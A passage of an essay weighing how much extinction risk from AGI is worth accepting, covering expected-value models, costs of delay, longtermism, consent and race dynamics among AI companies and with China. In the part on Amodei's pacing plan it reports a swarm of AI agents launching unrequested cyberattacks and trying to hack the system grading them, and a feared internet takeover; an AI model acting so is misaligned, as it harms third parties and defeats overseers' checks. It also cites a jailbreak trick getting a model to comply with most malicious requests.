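The answer depends almost entirely on *M*, which nobody knows. Curing a few major diseases would probably add years rather than centuries, because a person who escapes cancer at 80 is still ageing and will soon get another disease. In that case, a risk like Hubinger's, somewhere above 10%, would be about the most a self-interested person should accept. The very high limits apply only if medicine can slow or reverse ageing itself.

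Nick Bostrom thinks a successful superintelligence could provide such medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year. People who kept that death rate for good would live about 1,400 more years on average, so someone with 40 years left should accept any risk below 97%. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill them. Some critics compare it to Russian roulette instead, but someone who refuses to play can expect to go on living, unlike the heart patient.

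The formula values every extra year equally, which few people believe is right. At *M* = 80, it implies that a person should be indifferent between keeping their remaining life as it is and taking a coin flip that would either double it or kill them immediately. Bostrom thinks few people would take that bet, even if offered an extra $10,000. He therefore tried versions in which additional years gradually lose value and distant years count for less. With typical figures from health economics, and a life after AGI twice as good as the present one, launching immediately was still better than never launching at a risk of 50%, but not at 80%.

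### Wealth justifies less risk than health

The builders also promise prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studied how much risk that could justify. He imagined an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asked how long a society should keep it running. He made up the 1% for illustration.

Running the AI for another year increases consumption but endangers everyone's life, so whether to do it depends on what a year of life is worth. Jones estimates that value at about $250,000 for an average American, or six times what that person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value an extra dollar less and staying alive more. Under Jones's assumptions, people should turn the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

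How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and people should run the AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never turn it on, for either value of γ.

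Jones then supposed that society takes the whole risk at once and that AI might also halve death rates, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each outcome.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
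| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth isn't worth an 8% chance of extinction, because there is a limit to how good money can make a year of life. Longer life escapes this limit, since it is more of the very thing that extinction would take away. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26% in Jones's formula without any extra growth at all. (The simpler formula above gives 50% for a doubled lifespan. Jones gets less mainly because he gives distant years less weight.)

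Someone who puts the risk at 10% and wants AGI mainly for prosperity therefore has a weak case, unless they think extra wealth remains almost as valuable as people get richer. Jones starts from American living standards and notes that people in the poorest countries would have reason to accept more risk for wealth. But most of the people deciding whether to build AGI are already well off.

### What a year's wait costs

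The comparison so far has been between building AGI now and never building it, but a company or government could also wait while researchers make the technology safer.

Let *m* be a person's chance of dying from ordinary causes during the next year, and *d* the amount by which a year of safety work lowers the risk from AGI. If developers build now, the person gets the *M* years with probability 1 − *p*. If developers wait, the person has to survive the year first, so the probability is (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*). Ignoring the value of the year itself, waiting is better if

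*d* > *m* × (1 − *p*), approximately.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population. If AGI carries a 10% risk of extinction, waiting a year benefits the average person if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, to 9.3% or less. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country benefits if the risk falls by 0.06 points. An 80-year-old, who has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year, benefits only if the risk falls by four or five points.

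*M* has dropped out of the calculation because people who wait and survive still get the longer life. So the length of that life gives them almost no reason to hurry. Someone can believe that AGI will let people live for a thousand years, and that a 50% risk of extinction would be better than never having AGI, and still want to wait for a small gain in safety.

This makes self-interest a poor explanation for haste among many of the people building AGI. Many researchers at frontier companies are young, healthy and well paid. If they care mostly about their own survival, they should be among the most eager to wait. Bostrom also concludes that comfortable, secure people have more reason to wait, and thinks that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want AGI early. Concern for a sick parent could give a young researcher a reason to hurry, but concern for grandchildren is a reason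 to wait, and Bostrom guesses that such concerns roughly cancel out.

Amodei is asking for a wait of this kind. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to improve alignment. If his 25% estimate were purely a risk of extinction, a two-year wait would need to lower it by only about 1.1 percentage points to benefit the average person, and a reduction he called great would surely be several times larger. His medical motive is therefore compatible with his call for pacing.

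Bostrom calculated the best length of delay for many combinations of risk and progress. The table shows some of his results from a version that counts all years of life equally.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its level | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
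| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Bostrom finds that long delays make sense only when safety research is progressing at a moderate pace, and mostly when the risk starts high. If research is very slow, there is little point in waiting, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These figures probably overstate the harm from short delays. Bostrom assumes that people face a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives them 40 years left on average. That rate is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of their risk of dying lies decades ahead. In the table's case where the risk from AGI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, putting the actual death rate into his formula lengthens the best delay from eight months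 to about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat lower, because any fixed group of people dies faster as it ages, but it is still years rather than months.

Bostrom would rather pause late than early, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, it could drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His advice also relies on developers being willing to stop when AGI is finally within reach and a rival may be only months behind.

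Jones left delay out of his main calculations, though he recognised that waiting until the risk was lower might be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones's model to cover pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected version showed cases where a pause was best.

Spending can also lower the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year for a decade, except where the risk was low and spending did little to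 reduce it. The average optimal spending across his simulations was above 8% of GDP. These calculations gave no weight to future generations. On this reasoning, even a purely selfish person should accept a gamble on AGI only if it comes with a very large effort to improve the odds.

### Cures without AGI

AI systems that are far from superintelligent, or that work only on biology, might find many of the same treatments as AGI. People who defend AGI on medical grounds may therefore be wrong to compare it with a world where people keep dying at today's rate.

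Such treatments would weaken the case for taking a risk because they would raise *L*, the years that people have left without AGI. If *L* went from 40 to 60 while *M* stayed at 80, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 50% to 25%. They would also lower *m*, so people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom accepts this, and gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. It might then make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, when safety research had made the risk very small, since most people alive today could still expect to be alive then.

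He doubts that such breakthroughs will come quickly without AGI, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people worldwide. That is a fair point about the next few years, but a treatment invented by a superintelligence would face some of the same delays unless doctors were willing to skip the trials. Nobody knows whether ageing is too complicated for anything less than a superintelligence to solve. If it is, the medical argument for building one still holds. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If models short of superintelligence can do much of that work, the prospect of those cures is a good reason to build those models but a much weaker reason to go further.

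### People who do not exist yet

Nearly all of these calculations ignore future generations. Longtermism is the view that our decisions now should give great weight to the many people who may live in the far future. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can justify a delay. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that every life counts equally. A year's delay would deprive about 62 million people of their chance of a longer life, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.006 percentage points. That is less than a hundredth of the reduction needed when only existing people count.

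Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays in developing technology could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In the online discussion of his new paper, he said he wouldn't defend the existing-people view as the correct one. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics and wanted to find out what follows from it.

Matthew Barnett, who wants AI development to go faster, gives existing people much more weight. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he bases his case on the benefits he expects for billions of people alive today, such as faster medical progress and much greater prosperity. He notes that hardly anyone brings up the next billion years when discussing anything other than AI. Almost nobody would agree to a catastrophic war because somebody had calculated that it would do enormous good over that time. He thinks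 it is right to reject such arguments, because people can't predict effects so far ahead.

Barnett has also argued that longtermism doesn't support delay as clearly as its followers suppose. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, AIs that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Someone who counts all conscious minds equally needs a reason to think that this civilisation would be worth less than a human one. He suspects that many supporters of delay have no such reason and are simply attached to the human species. He doesn't deny that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but if their deaths are what matters, then the deaths that faster medical progress could prevent matter in the same way. On his account, concern for existing people alone justifies delay only if the risk of extinction is high.

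Barnett is right about a long or permanent halt. Few people alive today would benefit from a century-long ban unless the risk were very high. His argument is much less convincing against a short delay. The average living person gains from waiting a year if the wait lowers a 10% risk by 0.7 percentage points, even if we give no weight to future generations or to preserving the human species for its own sake. The case for a short delay therefore depends on how much safer a year would make us. Barnett may think the answer is very little, but that is a claim about research, and people can disagree with it whatever they think about the far future.

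His point about AI successors also depends on what they would be like. They might not be conscious, or they might fill the universe with things that nobody, human or otherwise, has reason to value. He replies that they could equally be better than us, and that nobody has shown which is more likely. Both claims are true, but they are a poor reason to make an irreversible change.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made several objections in the discussion under Bostrom's paper. One is that the far future is usually impossible to foresee, but extinction is an exception, because a country whose people are all dead will still not exist in a thousand years. Another is that living people care about what happens after their deaths, which is left out if we count only the years of life that existing people get. Habryka thinks almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone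 had become infertile, even if everyone alive went on to have a happy life.

It is unclear how strong that concern is. Another participant in the discussion pointed to falling birth rates and to how little governments sacrifice for later generations. The same participant quoted a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

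Habryka also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. If each generation took a 20% risk of extinction to save itself, humanity would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten generations. The objection is weaker if one success would be enough, since people who had already stopped ageing would not need to gamble again. But it still shows that the existing-people view does not protect anyone born after the decision.

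Caring about the future can also lead to accepting more risk. When Jones gave future years much more weight, the acceptable risk fell towards zero if AI brought only wealth. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result again comes from comparing AGI now with no AGI ever. If a society can wait and lower the risk first, future generations get both longer lives and a better chance of existing.

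### Who takes the risk, and who decides

Bostrom's heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, but with AGI a few companies would make that choice for eight billion people, most of whom haven't been asked. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of the paper, objecting that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and treats the timing of surgery as a social planner's decision. Bostrom replied that one can work out what would be good for people without settling who should decide. That is a reasonable defence of his paper, but it doesn't help an executive who wants to use its conclusion, because the executive is one of the people deciding.

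The people affected also disagree. A year's delay in launching AGI that clearly benefits a 25-year-old may seriously harm an 80-year-old, so no launch date suits both. Some people would refuse the gamble however good the odds were. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, has more to gain from an early launch than most younger people, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration that he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent".

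Supporters of speed can answer that waiting also affects people without their consent. The 62 million people who die during a year's delay didn't agree to it, and AGI might have saved some of them. This is the best reply to the consent objection, but failing to save someone with a technology that doesn't exist yet is different from killing someone who would otherwise have lived. Medical rules already reflect this difference, since doctors may not test a promising drug on people who haven't agreed to take it, even when a quicker trial might save many lives.

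It is impossible to get everyone on Earth to consent, either to building AGI or to stopping. But people can reasonably expect governments that answer to them to have a say before a company takes such a risk. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and cites the need for public deliberation as another reason for pacing. For now, the companies still decide most of this themselves.

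Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, explained in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) why people who know AGI could cause extinction might still build it. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on people other than the one who takes the risk. Economists call such harm an externality. An example is a factory's pollution, which mostly harms people who don't own the factory. A person who risks humanity for private gain will therefore take more risk than is good for everyone, even if they aren't especially selfish and want humanity to survive.

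In one of Grace's examples, someone has to decide whether to deploy the largest AI model so far or call off the project. They think there is a 1% chance that this model will threaten humanity, but calling it off would badly damage their career. On a simple calculation, if calling it off would end their career, they should do so only if they value humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as that career. They value it a great deal, but less than ten times as much, so they go ahead. In a more ordinary example, someone can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100, and believes that relying on such systems is slowly taking power away from humanity. They hire the AI lawyer because it saves money and one person's choice adds very little to the problem.

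The comparison with pollution is limited because most of the benefits of AGI, like the risks, would go to other people. A cure for Alzheimer's would help millions who have never worked for an AI company. The externality therefore doesn't show that AGI is a bad gamble for humanity as a whole. It matters most for the gains that builders keep for themselves, such as salaries, shares and a place in history, which could lead them to launch when the average person would do better to wait.

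Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. Better safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. If they cut the risk from 60% to 30%, a selfish developer who would have held back might decide to launch.

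Grace adds that people personally lose even less by taking the risk when they expect others to take it anyway, because holding back would mean giving up the benefits without saving anyone.

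## If one company stopped, would another build it anyway?

The expectation that others will take the risk anyway is also central to the companies' own case for building AGI. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. With the point about China that Anthropic usually adds, the argument has four steps:

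1. Someone will build AGI whether or not this developer does.
2. The danger depends on who builds it.
3. A careful developer can reduce the danger only from a place at or near the frontier.
4. It is better for democracies to be ahead than for authoritarian states, especially China.

Companies use this argument about their competitors, and governments use it about rival states. A step in the argument can be true in one case and doubtful in the other. Google would almost certainly carry on if OpenAI closed tomorrow, but it is much less clear what China would do if every American company stopped.

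### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei's version of the argument relies more on influencing other companies than on reaching AGI first. In the second of his essays on pacing, he describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its responsible practices attract recruits whom those companies then want back. When a candidate joins because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says this makes AI less risky than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. That is a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. He also acknowledges a tension, since a company in the lead can do more to improve the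 others' practices, but being ahead speeds up the whole field.

In September 2026 he decided that developers also had to slow down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, with the AI company Hugging Face among the targets, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

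1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

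Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

In November he turned the plan into five principles for legislation, described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Outside evaluators would become compulsory. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period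 on its own.

### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of why developers in a race might take fewer precautions than they would like. Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care *k* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care builds AGI first. Its AI works with probability *k* and otherwise causes a disaster.

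A team scores 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *k* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting care when the gain equals the loss:

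*k* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *k* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the care they take.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ = 2. At that value, the largest possible difference in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

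| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams have less reason to gamble when they know nothing about their position than when they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. AI companies publish test scores with most new models, so the real race is probably closest to the last column. In that case, the leading team's care equals its lead over the next team divided by *e*, up to complete safety.

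More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

On the whole, the model counts against founding another AI company, but it assumes that every team has the same motives, so it leaves out a company that joins because it would be more careful than the rest. It also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it accepts the delay. People who believe in doom by default think no team has that option yet.

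### When a careful newcomer helps

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 20% without the careful company. If the company enters, it has a 40% chance of building AGI first, and in that case the risk is only 12%. But its entry also speeds up the race, which adds *s* percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The total is then

0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 20% + *s* = 16.8% + *s*.

The company makes the world safer only if *s* is less than 3.2 points. In general, *s* must be less than the company's chance of winning multiplied by the amount by which its care would reduce the risk.

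| Chance that the careful company is first | Risk if it is first | Most that its entry can add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 3.2 points |
| 20% | 12% | 1.6 points |
| 40% | 18% | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 18% | 0.4 points |

A race to the top would help. If rivals copied enough of the company's practices to cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the limit in the first row would rise from 3.2 points to 4.4. Even a company with no chance of winning could do some good this way.

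The harm *s* comes largely from lost time. If each extra year of safety work before AGI lowered the risk by four points, it would take almost ten months to lower it by 3.2 points. The company would do more harm than good if it brought AGI forward by longer than that. If each year lowered the risk by eight points, the limit would be about five months. So the more strongly Amodei believes that an extra year or two would make AI safer, the more he should worry about how far his company has brought AGI forward.

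He can reply that time was less valuable when Anthropic started. In his September essay he wrote that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about laboratory research, but legislators and the public could also have used the extra time.

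Leaving the race is a different decision from entering it, as RogerDearnaley argued in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He wrote that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds AGI quickly and a 60% chance when someone else does. Closing Anthropic wouldn't undo whatever it has already done to speed up the race. So even if founding the company was a mistake, its managers may be right to continue. But each new model puts more pressure on competitors, so the question of whether to continue comes up again with each one.

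### Has Anthropic sped up the race or improved it?

The best evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's good practices is Amodei's account of what happened after his recruits spoke to other companies. He is well placed to know but has an obvious interest in believing it. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all publicly backed the September plan within hours, though executives can endorse a plan without slowing anything down. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended steps like Anthropic's evaluators for the whole industry.

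Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose dangers Amodei describes. When Karpf wrote, the company was beating OpenAI "at its own game" and preparing to go public. He thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Such a successful rival gives OpenAI and Google a strong reason to hurry, whatever its founders intended.

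Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence along with a race to the top. He thinks this isn't worth it because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top works to some extent for companies that aren't in the lead. A careful developer may need good models to be taken seriously, but by Amodei's account it doesn't need the best ones.

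Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. It started from nothing and reached the front of a close race in about five years, so it probably sped the race up, but nobody knows by how much. In the example, whether it did good or harm would depend on whether the speedup was two months or twelve.

The other uncertain number is how much safer AGI would be if Anthropic built it. Amodei says his own company has had incidents like the one with OpenAI's agents, though less severe. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, wrote an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). In it he rejects the claim that only one company would use AGI morally, and says that none of them is prepared to build it safely. If he is right, the 12% in the example should be close to 20%, and having a careful company build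 AGI first would help very little.

### Would China build it anyway?

If one company stopped, others would soon take its place. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even if the leader stopped, AGI would probably arrive only a few months later.

If every American company stopped, the delay would depend mostly on China. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) described the lead as "at least several months". Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the lead shrinking from 12–14 months to two or three, while Noahpinion maintains that the US is still ahead in models, computing power and revenue. These estimates may measure different things. A Chinese model can come close to an American one on a popular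 test and still be well behind at long or unusual tasks.

China may also be less able to continue alone than a gap of a few months suggests. Anthropic says the gap is short because Chinese companies have talented staff, get around American export controls on chips, and use distillation, which means training their models on the output of American ones. It expects the Chinese firm Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If that is right, an American halt would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy and too few chips to move ahead quickly. They might still build AGI, but years later than the short gap implies.

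Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't take it back, so a halt wouldn't affect copies that people already have. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies often release open-weight models, although they now seem to be keeping their best models private. But the existing copies aren't AGI, and training a much stronger model still takes an enormous number of chips.

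### Is a lead over China worth the risk?

Anthropic argues that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and that AI could do this work instead. It adds that whoever leads in AI will gain a military advantage. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software weaknesses and combine them without human help, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

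The company also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese firm DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but little evidence about whether a Chinese superintelligence would be harder to control than an American one, because neither country has a reliable method for controlling one.

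Some critics think Anthropic exaggerates the threat from China. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence to religious faith. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule at home doesn't make a country dangerous to others, and notes that Amodei himself expects Chinese citizens to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. That argument is incomplete, because Anthropic also accuses the Chinese government of hacking other countries, and the permanent repression of more than a billion people would be terrible even if it stopped at the border.

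A stronger objection is that winning the race may not bring lasting dominance. People who argue for racing often assume that AI could give one state what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as a hidden premise that needs its own defence. Asia Society rejects it, arguing that rivals would copy AGI as they copied the atomic bomb, on which the US had a monopoly for only four years. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. If there is no finish line, falling behind is less serious than extinction because a country can still catch up later.

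The case for hurrying is much stronger if self-improving AI could turn a lead of a few months into permanent power. But that is also when a developer in a hurry is most likely to lose control of what it has built. The argument works best if AI advances fast enough for a small lead to be decisive but slowly enough for the leader to keep control. That may happen, but people who cite China rarely explain why they expect it.

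A country can take some precautions and still stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Amodei wants to combine regulation with tighter controls on chips, distillation and remote access to data centres. Anthropic hopes such controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

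However, no company can use that lead to slow down on its own. In the race model, how careful the leader is depends on how far ahead it is of the nearest team, and Anthropic's nearest rival is another American company. A two-year lead over China makes AGI safer only if the American companies agree to use it for safety work, or the government forces them to. Amodei's argument about China therefore depends most on his second step.

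Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any US lead. His group estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He says this would help but wouldn't remove the need for a deal with China.

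### Who would stop if everyone else did?

Some developers would prefer that everyone stop but don't dare to go first, which is what people often mean when they call the race a coordination problem. This isn't true of other developers, and an outsider can't tell which are which just from seeing that they are all building. The table shows three possibilities for a developer with one rival.

| What the developer mainly wants | If the rival stopped, it would | It would rather see | What could make it stop |
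|---|---|---|---|
| Not to fall behind | Stop too | Both stop | Proof that the rival has stopped |
| To get ahead | Keep building | Both stop | An agreement with inspections and penalties |
| To have AGI soon | Keep building | Both build | A change of mind, or a law it can't block |

Developers who fear falling behind or hope to get ahead have a coordination problem, because by their own standards they would all be better off if they all stopped. A developer that wants AGI soon does not have this problem. It can still blame its rivals, since they are also building AGI, but it would continue even if they stopped.

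In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first is about rivals, so a treaty that China reliably kept would address that reason but not the other two.

A week later, Amodei sounded more open to a joint halt. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on December 6 that the US should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low" but wrote that "we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that Amodei wants a pause that each side can verify. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)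 reports that he doubts such an agreement would last and prefers regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. His position on slowing down is clearer than his position on stopping. He wants to slow down, and he wants the law to make his competitors do the same. How much Anthropic and the others slow down without such a law is a separate test of what they believe.

Many of the people who would have to agree don't share the fear. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang dissented from the September plan and that Washington called it a hoax. CFR's *The real AI race isn't about models, it's about compute* describes a speech in which President Xi Jinping set out a plan for China to become the world's leading AI provider. Inspections can't overcome this disagreement about risk, because someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to stop, even with perfect proof that everyone else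 has.

The objection that China would build AGI anyway doesn't apply to what most supporters of a pause want. Astral Codex Ten notes that they are mainly asking for a mutual pause, and that even Pause AI, the most extreme group it discusses, wants a treaty that China would also sign.

### Does believing in the race create it?

Each side's preparations give the other a reason to hurry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general American concern about misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 turned into concern about China. The US then set out to lead in AGI and to hold China back, starting with the chip controls of October 2022. An American company's plan for a 12-to-24-month lead in a technology with military uses must look to Chinese officials like a good reason to speed up. In the race model, such a rise in enmity makes everyone less careful.

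Bengio's example is the atomic bomb. In 1946 the US offered to put the weapon under international control, but the plan failed within a year because, as he tells it, neither side would leave the race first. He accepts that executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors, but he quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council, "We have a choice in front of us", and says the heads of the big AI companies don't act as if they believe it.

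Anthropic and Noahpinion think China is more likely to cooperate if the US is comfortably ahead. Lifland instead wants the US to pause AI research first, to show that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insists on racing, Lifland wants the US to resume as slowly as it safely can. A country far behind might welcome an agreement that holds back the leader, or might refuse one that keeps it in second place, so neither plan is obviously right. Amodei's November essay mentions a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, so the two governments have at least begun to talk.

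In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders compares joining this race to joining the Manhattan Project, which people could also plausibly defend as a smaller horror that would prevent a greater one. He recommends principles that would help people find out whether building a dangerous technology first is the best course or they merely believe it is. One such principle might be to decide in advance what would count as proof that rivals had stopped. A developer that refuses every proposed form of proof probably has other reasons for building.

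Karpf worries about who writes the rules. He says the proposals in Amodei's September plan all benefit Anthropic, and that the plan relies on the industry to regulate itself. He argues that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in the banks, while evaluators who work at Anthropic's invitation could end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. The evaluators would also earn far less than the staff they check, which would tempt them to apply for jobs at the company.

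Amodei's November essay partly answers this. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defects can endanger everyone. His proposal is hard to describe as self-regulation, since the government could block training runs at any frontier company, including his own, and companies that followed the new rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Karpf is still right that rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would burden Anthropic less than its competitors, though this would be true of any company that adopted good rules early.

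Bengio's objection is harder to answer, because he denies that anyone can yet build AGI safely, even without rushing. Amodei believes it is possible, and the rest of the race argument depends on his being right, because if he is wrong, it makes no difference which company or country builds it first.

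## Does one worried employee change anything by staying or leaving?

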